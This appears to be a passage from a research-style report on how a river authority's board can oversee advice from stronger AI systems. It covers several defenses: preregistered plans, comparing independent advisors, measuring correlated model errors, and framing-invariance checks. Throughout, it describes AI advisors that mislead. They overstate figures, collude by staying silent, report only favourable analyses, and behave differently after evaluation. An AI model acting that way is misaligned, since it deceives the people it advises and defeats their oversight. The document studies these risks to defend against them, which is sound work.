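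Miao and colleagues also found that gaps similar to the original ones remained when they told agents with opposing personas exactly which quantity to estimate. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds and could see its earlier results. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The results diverged over the later rounds, and diverged further when each agent picked one of its 100 analyses to report.

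That pattern is a reason to commit to a full analysis plan before anyone sees a result. The plan would specify the data, the measures, the adjustments and the result that counts, so that an agent could not search for an analysis that supports its preferred answer or choose one at the end. For the river authority, it would name the rainfall records, the flood heights, the discount rate and the cost items. The agent could still report that the plan had failed, for example because a gauge was broken for ten years, but any alternative analysis would go in a separate part of its report.

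A plan fixed in advance can also be bad, and the board may have no good reason to prefer one sound method to another. Miao and colleagues instead have agents run many sound analyses and see where a reported result falls among them. Their m-value is the probability that another acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. One run of 100 analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and mapping the whole range for one question cost about $100. When they applied this to human researchers' analyses of immigration and welfare, 13.5 percent fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the range. The range depends on the agents that produce it, so a bias that all of them share will not show up.

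### When people ask the wrong questions

This defense assumes that people know what to ask, and often they don't. In Ramesh and colleagues' study, nine of the 15 participants had trouble starting the conversation or deciding which details to give. Six eventually left this to the chatbot, for example by telling it to ask whatever it needed to know. People who have the least idea what to ask are the most likely to let the chatbot set the agenda and the least able to notice where it is leading them.

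Knowing the subject appears to help users considerably. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent. Sessions whose users looked like novices in the subject ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. An AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some of the link may be an artifact of its ratings. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so the river board may need a competent local engineer more than a world authority on floods.

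The trusted model can fill some gaps, but it is weaker than the AI it helps to question. It may remind the board to ask about maintenance costs but miss that higher levees would push water onto the next town. It may also have the same leanings as the stronger AI. Yang's four agents came from four different developers, yet all ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of cancer and vaccination as the least likely. A trusted model with the same leanings might never suggest a question about the "vaccine", and adding more models like it would not correct the omission.

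When people write the questions, their own framing can also affect the answers. IBTimes UK's *AI Gives Better Financial Advice Than Expected, Researchers Say* describes a study by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues at MIT and Stanford that simulated decades of financial decisions based on AI advice. Men tended to use words like "strategy" and "growth" in their prompts, while women more often mentioned family and pay. The AI recommended more stocks to the men, and by age 60 the women in the simulation had about $50,000 less. Wording explained part of the difference, but the model also changed its advice when the only sign that a prompt came from a woman was a label.

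A river board that asks "How high should the levees be?" has likewise ruled out two of its three options before the AI answers. Columbia Business School summarizes research on how the order, framing and labels in a prompt affect the answer. Telling the model to ignore the order did little, but combining the answers to several differently worded prompts canceled out the bias of any one of them. The board could have each member write the questions separately, then submit all the versions. That would even out differences in wording, but if every version asks how high the levees should be, the combined answer will still leave out the other two options.

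### Expert time and lost discoveries

Writing the questions takes skilled people away from other work. If five people spend two hours on the criteria and the list, the preparation takes ten hours of work. That is about nine times the median of 65 minutes that analysts in Anthropic's trial needed to finish their whole task with the agent. The preparation takes more work when the questions also have to settle the method. In the programming sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Choices of method such as those in Anthropic's trial can look like mere "how" decisions, and a board that wants to control them has to do some of the work it hoped to delegate.

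A board can reduce this burden by reserving the full procedure for decisions that are expensive to reverse, and by reusing its lists, since most of the questions for one levee decision will also apply to the next. Romer and Rosenthal point to another drawback of opening up the agenda. A single proposer always produces a decision and seems to keep the effort of deciding low, while a board on which everyone may propose can keep voting without settling on a decision if its majority preferences form a cycle.

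Missed discoveries may be a bigger loss than the time. In *ChainBuddy* (2024), a test of an assistant that helps people build AI workflows, the assistant's questions broadened some users' thinking. One participant said the questions led to the realization, "Oh, it's true, I can do this." Others worried that the assistant had influenced how they approached the problem. Both reactions make sense, because a question that raises a new possibility also directs attention to it. If the stronger AI may only answer questions, the river board could get flawless answers to everything it asks and still not learn about the town downstream.

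The main reply to this objection is the separate list, which lets the AI raise the downstream town, but only after the board has a provisional decision to compare the suggestion with. The list still gives the AI some influence over the agenda, because the AI can put the questions that favor levees first or bury an awkward one among two hundred. The board can limit the number of suggestions, shuffle them, and have the trusted model reword them neutrally. When the board adopts a suggestion, it should ask that question about all three options. Otherwise the AI could raise downstream flooding against levees and leave out the drawbacks of buyouts. Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest checking the answers to these questions with particular care, because people were most likely to miss errors on subjects the AI had raised.

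## Comparing several independent AI advisors

A board that has written its own questions can put them to more than one AI. If an analyst in Anthropic's trial had consulted two agents whose positions were set by separate coin flips, the agents would have argued for different options on at least one of the four choices of method 15 times out of 16. The analyst would then have known there was a choice to make. But if similar training had made both agents lean the same way, the analyst would have heard the same case from both.

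### The procedure

For the river authority, the comparison could work like this:

1. The board picks about three systems from different developers, preferably with different training data and different operating instructions.
2. It puts the same questions to each system in a fresh session and keeps each one from seeing the others' answers. (Advisors that answer each other are debating, which is a separate defense.)
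3. Each system returns a recommendation, its reasons, every option it considered, and the facts that would change its recommendation.
4. A staff member or a trusted model sets the answers side by side and marks the differences. Overlap between the option lists also helps an omission audit.
5. The board traces each disagreement to its source. If the advisors differ over a calculation, the board asks for a certified result. If they differ over a method or a value, the board decides for itself.
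6. Where the advisors agree, the board checks how often the same systems have been wrong together on questions with known answers.

The advisors' reasons deserve as much attention as their recommendations. Two advisors may both prefer levees, one because it expects restoration to take twenty years and the other because it expects farmers to refuse to sell their land. The board can check each of these claims.

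### What agreement is worth

Agreement between advisors is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose $n$ advisors each estimate the height of the worst flood. Their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how widely they scatter, and any two advisors' errors have correlation $r$. If $r = 0$, one advisor's error does not help predict another's, while if $r = 1$, all the advisors make the same error.

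The variance of their average estimate adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ shared terms of size $r\sigma^2$:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}.$$

With $m$ fully independent advisors, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisors:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Five advisors with a correlation of 0.6 count as $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent advisors. As the number of advisors grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation, so no number of such advisors can count as more than about 1.7.

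| Error correlation | 3 advisors | 5 advisors | 10 advisors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The formula covers only errors that vary from question to question. If every advisor overstates the cost of every restoration project by 10 million dollars, that constant error does not affect $r$, and averaging does not remove it. Advisors that appear independent by this measure can therefore still share a bias.

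### How often current models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A board that picks advisors from different companies could therefore still get two that make nearly all the same mistakes.

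Leading models from 2026 show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers on 400 test items:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
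| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the first row come from three companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number, because the two groups had few errors in common. The larger panel did not produce the best majority vote on these items, since the small models were often wrong. The effective number measures how much independent information a panel holds, and a majority vote can fail to use that information. A weaker, unusual model may therefore be worth consulting for the objections it raises, even if the board would never give it an equal vote.

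AI advisors can also all agree on a wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Using only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, and asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it.

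Some of these shared errors may be faults in the tests. If an answer key is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong on the same question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions, similar training data and shared misconceptions as possible explanations for the confident wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models had in common. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause in their tests either. The true correlation between the best models could therefore be somewhat lower than the measured one, but a board cannot safely assume that it is.

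Asking the same model again does not provide a second opinion. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that one model's ten ratings of the same item were worth between one and two independent ratings.

Investigating disagreements among AI advisors can be more useful than counting their votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. When the majority was wrong, a lawyer who looked into the disagreement would often have found the right answer among the minority, if they could recognize it.

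### One biased advisor, then two

Advisors may also mislead because they want a different outcome than the person they advise. Economists have studied this for decades in models where advisors face no direct penalty for what they say and the listener cannot check it. These models therefore apply to judgments that no certified result covers.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a single advisor who knows the facts and has a known bias. Suppose a board is deciding how much to raise a levee, and the best increase is anywhere from 0 to 4 metres, with every value equally likely. Its AI advisor knows the best increase but wants half a metre more. If the board believed the AI's exact figures, the AI would add half a metre to the true one. If the board then subtracted half a metre, the AI would add more, so the board can't rely on any exact figure.

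A rough answer can still be credible. Suppose the AI can report either "less than 1 metre" or "more than 1 metre", and the board builds to the middle of the reported range, which is 0.5 or 2.5 metres. When the best height is exactly 1 metre, the AI prefers 1.5 metres, half a metre more than the board, and this is equally far from 0.5 and 2.5. The AI therefore prefers the lower option when the best height is below 1 metre and the higher option when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. But the board learns only which of the two ranges contains the best height. If the AI wanted a full metre more than the board, it could not credibly convey anything.

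Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second advisor, who speaks after hearing the first. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both helps the board no more than consulting only the less biased one. If their biases are opposed, consulting both improves the decision, at least when the biases are moderate.

Keeping advisors with the same bias apart can help the board get honest reports, but not reliably. Suppose two AIs each want half a metre too much, and the board promises to build the lower of the two heights they report. If the best height is 2 metres and one AI reports 2, the other gains nothing by reporting 2.5, so honesty is stable. But if both report 2.5, the board builds 2.5 and each AI gets what it wants. Neither has a reason to change its report, and the board sees perfect agreement. The AIs could reach this outcome without communicating, because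 similar training could give both the habit of overstating the height.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that two advisors can reveal much more when a decision has several dimensions. Suppose the board must choose both a levee height and an area of floodplain. One AI wants higher levees than the board does but agrees with it about the floodplain. The other wants more floodplain but agrees with the board about height. The board can learn the truth about both by asking each AI only about the matter on which that AI has no bias, however strong the biases are. More generally, each advisor agrees with the board along some direction, and two advisors can cover the whole decision unless their biases lie along the same line. But the board must know the direction of each advisor's bias to use this method, and it consulted several AIs because it could not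 judge their goals.

### When opposed advisors serve the user

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when competition between misaligned AIs gives a user the same benefit as one perfectly aligned AI. Their condition concerns the whole group. Let $u(a,y)$ be the value to the user of action $a$ when the facts are $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be the value to AI number $i$. There must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that sum to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and every set of facts

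$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

Some mix of the AIs' interests must match the user's interests to within $\varepsilon$, but no single AI has to come close. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each of which favors one company's drugs. If every relevant company has its own AI, the biases cancel out and the AIs' interests average to the doctor's own.

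Suppose the river board must choose between levees and floodplain restoration, and the right choice depends on the soil under the levees. On firm soil, levees are worth 10 to the board and restoration 4. On soft soil, levees are worth 2 and restoration 6. Both soils are equally likely, so a board that doesn't know the soil type builds levees, which are worth 6 on average. A board that knows the soil type chooses the better option for it and gets 8 on average.

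Two AIs know the soil. One values outcomes as the board does but adds 6 whenever the board builds levees, while the other subtracts 6. Their average therefore equals the board's value exactly:

| | Board | AI that favors levees | AI that opposes levees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI mentions the soil | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| At least one AI reveals the soil | 8 | 11 | 5 |

The AI that favors levees prefers to say nothing, but the other gains 5 by revealing the soil. Both staying silent is therefore not an equilibrium, a situation in which no AI gains by changing its behavior alone. The proof by Collina and colleagues generalizes this step. If revealing the truth would help the user, it raises the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, so at least one AI gains by revealing it. In every equilibrium, the user loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with having a perfectly aligned AI. This version of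 the result assumes that a single aligned AI could tell the user which action is best.

If both AIs favor levees by 6, each gets 12 from silence and 11 from revealing the soil. Neither mentions the soil, so the board builds levees on soft ground. The same happens if one AI adds 5 for levees and the other adds 7, because in this example only an AI that adds less than 4 gains by speaking. Revealing the soil could also be stable, since neither AI can hide it alone if both already reveal it. But both prefer silence, and the theorem no longer rules silence out.

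The theorem also assumes that each AI's behavior is fixed in advance and that the user knows it well enough to choose the best response. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who evaluates all the AIs, then works only with the best one. That is closer to how organizations buy software, but the evaluation has to measure how good the resulting decisions are. An AI that behaved well during the evaluation and differently afterwards would violate the assumption of fixed behavior.

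Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable mixes exist by rewording one prompt 100 ways and having a model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios with each version. A mix of the versions matched the original prompt's judgments much better than the best single version did. Since the versions were all attempts at the same target, their errors could be expected to scatter around it. A test with survey answers is more informative because it used real people's opinions and existing models' answers. Again, a mix of models often came closer to a person's views than any single model did.

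### Whether different models lean the same way

Evidence from another task suggests that models often lean the same way. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models from five families to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while keeping the original meaning. The models still changed the opinions in the posts, and did so in largely similar directions across families. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, the edits shifted posts toward supporting gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from much the same internet text.

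If every available model leans toward gun control, every mix of them does too. No mix then matches the views of a user without that lean, so the guarantee of Collina and colleagues does not apply. Eight of the nine models were open-weight and the task was editing, so the result may not carry over to advice on levees from the strongest systems. It does show that buying from several developers does not ensure opposed biases.

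A board can better detect an advisor's leanings by watching what it does with neutral material than by asking for its opinions. In the same tests, a model's stated opinions were only moderately correlated (0.41) with how it edited posts. On atheism, the models expressed favorable opinions but tended to edit posts against it.

The company that deploys a model can add its own bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on the social network X in which the AI model Grok explains posts. Grok supported posts against abortion more often than posts for abortion rights, and the researchers traced the difference to a single instruction from X about challenging mainstream narratives. So the board should compare the advisors' operating instructions, if it can obtain them, as well as their developers.

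### Many analysts on one dataset

Comparing advisors can reveal choices of method that a single advisor would make without mentioning them. In one project with human researchers, 29 teams analyzed the same data on whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI. They used the soccer data and two other datasets, four models, and five instructions that ranged from doubt about the hypothesis to open encouragement to search for support. An AI auditor reviewed all 4,946 analyses and passed 67 percent. Even in the analyses that passed, AI analysts with the same data, hypothesis and target quantity reached opposite conclusions. Their results varied with choices such as which background factors to adjust for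 and which years of data to combine.

The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instruction than under the most skeptical one, depending on the dataset. Most of this difference came from encouraging the AI to look for support. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The auditor rejected many of the most aggressive analyses, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

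The river board can compare many analysts' answers to see which analytical choices change the recommendation before anyone argues for an option. If ten analysts recommend levees and ten recommend restoration, and the split follows the discount rate each one used, the board knows it has to choose a discount rate.

The board should commission the analyses itself and keep count of them. Otherwise, an AI could run a hundred analyses and present only five that agree, each of them sound. Comparing analyses also cannot reveal a choice that every analyst makes the same way, even when the results vary widely. Bertran and colleagues warn that AI analysts may share blind spots from their training data, much as Yang's four agents shared beliefs about alcohol and vaccination.

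### What people do with a second opinion

Even a good panel of advisors helps only if people use its advice well. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone received advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some also saw another person's judgment.

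The second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI, whether it was wrong or right. In the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Accuracy did not change significantly. With shifts of that size, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time, and this AI was wrong a quarter of the time. A stronger AI would be wrong less often, so routine second opinions on factual questions could do more harm than good.

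The quality of the second opinions explains part of this result. Lu and colleagues report how often the second opinions matched the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Those figures imply that the second opinions that agreed with the AI most often were right about 72 percent of the time, while those that agreed least often were right only about 42 percent of the time, worse than a coin flip. People who saw the least accurate second opinions still became more confident in their correct decisions.

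In the second experiment, with 516 people, the effects were much the same when the researchers said the second opinion came from another AI. The opinions were still human judgments, so the experiment tested the effect of the label and not the errors of a real second model.

The third experiment let 336 people request second opinions, and most never did. Over-reliance was 47 percent among 31 people who requested them and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, compared with 61 percent among similar people without that option. Under-reliance did not rise significantly. Because these 31 people chose to ask, the comparison is weaker than a randomized one, but it still supports consulting the panel only where the board has doubts.

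In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three and five AI advisors with 348 people. The advisors were simple prediction programs, each 70 percent accurate, with explanations written by a language model. People made better decisions with three advisors than with one on two of the three tasks. Their accuracy at predicting a person's income, for example, rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent. Five advisors brought no significant gain over one on any task.

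In the income task, people who began with the right answer kept it 60 percent of the time when one of three advisors agreed with them, but only 21 percent of the time when none did. When five advisors split three to two, people lost confidence and their decisions did not improve. Three advisors may therefore suit a board better than five, and the board should look closely at a lone advisor's dissent before siding with the majority.

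### Computing, false alarms and coordination

Computing is usually the smallest cost. Even with an expensive model, three sets of answers to a list of questions would cost little compared with building a levee.

People's time costs more, and Kohli's results allow a rough estimate of how much work a board would face. Out of 1,000 items, the nine models disagreed on 681, and the majority was right on about 430 of those. A board that investigated every disagreement would have spent most of its effort on items the majority had already answered correctly, and it would still have missed 29 items on which all nine models agreed on the wrong answer. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, so ordinary questions should produce fewer disagreements. The board can reduce the work further by investigating only disagreements that could change its decision. For example, if two advisors estimate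 the cost of buyouts at $60 million and $65 million, and levees are the better choice at either price, the board doesn't need to resolve the difference.

Measuring how often the advisors err together also takes work. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of questions with trusted answers, and Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items. A river authority probably doesn't have 200 past flood decisions with known outcomes. It could pool cases with other authorities, though errors on routine cases may be a poor guide to errors on an unusual one.

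The number of disagreements the board has to resolve is also a poor guide to safety, because advisors can share errors. Advisors may agree because they are accurate or only because they are alike, and the more alike they are, the fewer disagreements they have and the more mistakes the board misses.

Advisors might also coordinate. The equilibrium in Collina and colleagues' work excludes only changes that one AI makes alone, so it does not directly cover AIs that act together. In the soil example, opposed biases make a deal to stay silent difficult. If both AIs stay silent, the one that favors levees gains 1 and the other loses 5, so the first AI's gain is too small to compensate the second. It would have to offer something from outside the decision, such as help with another matter. Two AIs that both favor levees need no deal, because each already prefers silence.

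Separate sessions and a ban on shared memory make explicit deals between advisors harder. The board can also avoid telling the advisors which other systems it is consulting. These measures don't stop two similar models from independently reaching the same strategy. To guard against that, the board needs an advisor with a different bias, who may have to be a person, such as an engineer who works for the town downstream.

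## Checking that a decision survives rewording and reframing

Three independent advisors can all tell a river authority's board that raised levees keep 80 of 100 homes dry in a five-metre flood. If none of them mentions that the same flood enters the other 20 homes, the board never reads the result in those terms, and it might have chosen differently if it had. An invariance check looks for decisions that change when the same facts are worded differently.

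Let $P$ be a set of presentations that the board accepts as stating the same result, and let $D(p)$ be the decision people make after reading presentation $p$. The decision passes the check if

$$D(p) = D(q) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and } q \text{ in } P.$$

When many people read each version, $D(p)$ is the share of readers who choose each option, and the check tests whether the shares differ between versions by more than chance would explain.

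In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986) count two descriptions as the same problem if the decision-maker would, on reflection, see them that way. The board, not the AI, therefore has to approve the set $P$.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) reports the disease-control experiment mentioned earlier, in which a change of wording cut support for a program from 72 to 22 percent. Students imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people. They chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of the 152 students who read this version chose the certain program.

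Another 155 students read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the certain program, 400 people would die. The other offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most chose the gamble. Both programs save 200 people on average, whichever way they are worded. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by arguing that people tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

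A second example involves two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 10 die during or soon after the operation, but 34 are alive after five years. Radiation kills nobody during treatment, but only 22 patients are alive after five years. Radiation looks better when the figures count deaths, because the drop from 10 immediate deaths to none stands out more than the rise from 90 survivors to 100. Tversky and Kahneman report that experienced physicians and business students with statistical training were as susceptible as patients. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, repeated both tests with students at Princeton:

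| Test | Choice counted | Worded as lives saved or survival | Worded as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, 1981 | Certain program | 72% | 22% |
| Disease problem, Princeton | Certain program | 72% | 32% |
| Lung cancer, original study | Radiation | 18% | 44% |
| Lung cancer, Princeton | Radiation | 27% | 51% |

LeBoeuf and Shafir also asked half of their students to justify their choices. This did not reduce the effect of the wording, so a board can't protect itself simply by requiring its members to give reasons.

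Splitting one decision into two can change people's choices as much as changing a word can. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of \$240 and a 25 percent chance of \$1,000, and the other between a sure loss of \$750 and a 75 percent chance of losing \$1,000. Most people (73 percent) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25 percent chance of winning \$240 and a 75 percent chance of losing \$760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning \$250 or losing \$750, which is better either way, but only 3 percent chose it. When 86 other people saw the combined outcomes, all of them chose the better pair. An AI that presented the funding of a levee and the risk of its failure as separate questions could likewise lead a board to choose a combination it would reject if it saw the two together.

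### The procedure

For the river authority, the check could work like this:

1. A staff member reduces the certified result to its content, which covers the options, the figures and the conditions under which they hold.
2. Someone other than the original AI writes the alternative versions. This can be a person or a trusted model. The versions might count dry homes or flooded homes, give monthly or yearly costs, and present linked decisions separately or together.
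3. Another person confirms that the versions are equivalent by deriving each one from the others. "Levees cut the number of flooded homes by three quarters" fails this test, because nobody can work out from it how many homes still flood.
4. The board decides what it will do if the check fails, before anyone sees a result.
5. Separate groups of readers, assigned at random, each read one version and choose an option.
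6. A staff member compares the groups' choices and the reasons they gave.

The fourth step prevents the board from running the check and then adopting whichever version supports the option it already liked. Averaging the groups' choices would not help, because the average would depend on how many versions of each kind the writer happened to produce. A failure means that these readers' choices depend on something besides the certified figures, such as their attitude to risk. The board can discuss that directly. It might ask whether it would accept the certain flooding of 20 homes to avoid a small chance of losing all 100, write down its answer, and then choose between the options. If members still waver, they can favor the option that is easiest to reverse.

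The readers should also know that their version was chosen at random. Otherwise they may reasonably take the wording as a hint about what the writer favors. Gigerenzer (2014), in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, cites experiments in which 80 to 94 percent of people chose to describe a treatment by its survival rate when the alternative was worse, and fewer did so when the alternative was better. Readers who know the wording was random have no such hint to follow, so any remaining difference between the groups is harder to justify.

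### Separate readers, and how many

Showing each board member both versions would be easier, but it can miss a strong framing effect on the first answer, because people who notice the connection can make their second answer match. In a second experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave students both versions of each problem. Students who enjoy thinking hard, according to a questionnaire, were no less influenced than other students by the first version they read, but their answers were more consistent across the two versions.

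Researchers usually try to hide the connection between two framings of the same question by separating them with unrelated questions or a delay (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, 2018, *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*). This is unlikely to work on a board member who has been thinking about the same levees for months.

Separate groups avoid this problem but have to be large. Suppose a share $p_1$ of readers would choose levees after one version and a share $p_2$ after the other, and let $\bar p$ be the average of the two. The number of readers needed for each version is about

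$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a shift from 50 to 65 percent, the top of the fraction is about 3.81 and the bottom is 0.0225, which gives 170 readers per version.

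| Shift in the share choosing levees | Readers per version | Readers for two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 72% to 22%, as in the disease problem | 15 | 30 |
| 50% to 80% | 39 | 78 |
| 50% to 65% | 170 | 340 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,565 | 3,130 |

A small board can't run the test on itself. Suppose a board had six members, twice as many as the river authority's, and three read each version. If all three readers of one version chose levees and all three readers of the other chose buyouts, the split could still be due to chance. Three votes for levees can be distributed among six people in 20 ways, and two of those produce a complete split, so it would occur 10 percent of the time even if wording made no difference.

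Passing the check is also weaker evidence than it may appear. If 170 people read each version and exactly half of each group chose levees, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would still extend about 11 percentage points in either direction, and a shift of that size could easily change a close vote.

The board therefore needs a stand-in panel, such as local residents or staff from other river authorities. It should treat the panel's result only as a warning about the wording, because the panel can't show what the board's own members would have done. The panel may also exaggerate the effect of wording, since Gigerenzer notes that patients react less to wording when the decision is real than when it is hypothetical. But having real money at stake doesn't remove the effect. When Tversky and Kahneman used real payoffs in a modified version of the two linked gambles, people's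 choices followed a similar pattern.

### What framing can change after a proof

Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, propose a model that separates the effect of framing from the effect of information. A framing $c$ gives the reader a starting belief $\mu_c(\omega)$, which is the probability the reader assigns to each possible state of the world $\omega$. The reader then receives a signal $s$, such as a test result, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities:

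$$\mu_c(\omega \mid s) = \frac{\mu_c(\omega)\,\pi(s \mid \omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} \mu_c(\omega')\,\pi(s \mid \omega')}.$$

Here $\pi(s \mid \omega)$ is the probability of receiving the signal in state $\omega$.

Suppose readers are 70 percent confident that the old levees' foundations are sound if a report calls the levees "a proven defense," but 40 percent confident if it calls them "an aging defense." The foundations then pass an inspection that passes 80 percent of sound foundations and 30 percent of unsound ones. Confidence rises to $0.56/(0.56+0.09)$, or 86 percent, among readers of the first report and to $0.32/(0.32+0.18)$, or 64 percent, among readers of the second. If the board raises levees only when it is at least 75 percent sure of the foundations, it would raise them after reading the first report but not the second, even though both groups saw the same inspection result and reasoned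 correctly from it.

Unlike an inspection, a proof that the foundations are sound can't succeed if they are unsound. In this model, both groups therefore end up certain that the foundations are sound, however likely they thought this was before, provided that they trust the check and didn't rule it out from the start. Framing can't change their belief in the proved statement, but it can still change their beliefs about everything the proof leaves open, such as whether the model of the river is right or whether farmers will sell their land.

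Dütting and colleagues assume that framing changes what people believe but not what they value. That assumption does not fit the disease problem well, because those students received exact figures for every outcome and their choices still varied with the wording. The board may therefore need an invariance check even when a proof covers every figure it reads.

### AI models as stand-in readers

A board could replace the human panel with AI models and have hundreds of responses within hours. Models do react to framing. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave three AI research agents simulated monthly investment returns and eight possible predictors. The agents had to build a forecast and conclude whether it would beat the historical average. Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents either that earlier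 research had found a genuine signal or that success was very unlikely. The data stayed the same across 160 simulated samples:

| Agent | Positive conclusions, skeptical sentence | No added sentence | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

These are not equivalence frames in the strict sense, because an agent that believes the sentence about earlier research has some reason to change its conclusion. But the optimistic sentence also produced more positive conclusions in samples that contained no signal. Terra's figures are harder to interpret because some of its forecasts exploited repeated sequences in the simulated data. When Liu counted those runs in the way least favorable to the finding, the gap between the optimistic and skeptical sentences shrank from 53 to 42 points.

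A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In another part of Liu's experiment, two runs of the same agent on the same data with the same instructions reached different conclusions 12 percent of the time for Opus, 15 percent for Sol and 20 percent for Terra. If a board runs a model once on each version and gets two different answers, the wording may not be the cause. The board needs to run each version several times, including the original, to see how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

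Comparing only the figures an AI reports can miss a shift in its conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two programming agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent completed 20 runs under each set of instructions. When the researchers told the agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis, the number of runs in which Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18. Its estimates barely moved, and the share that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, went from 19 to 26 percent, a change within the margin of error. The other agent, Codex, went from 3 favorable verdicts to 5.

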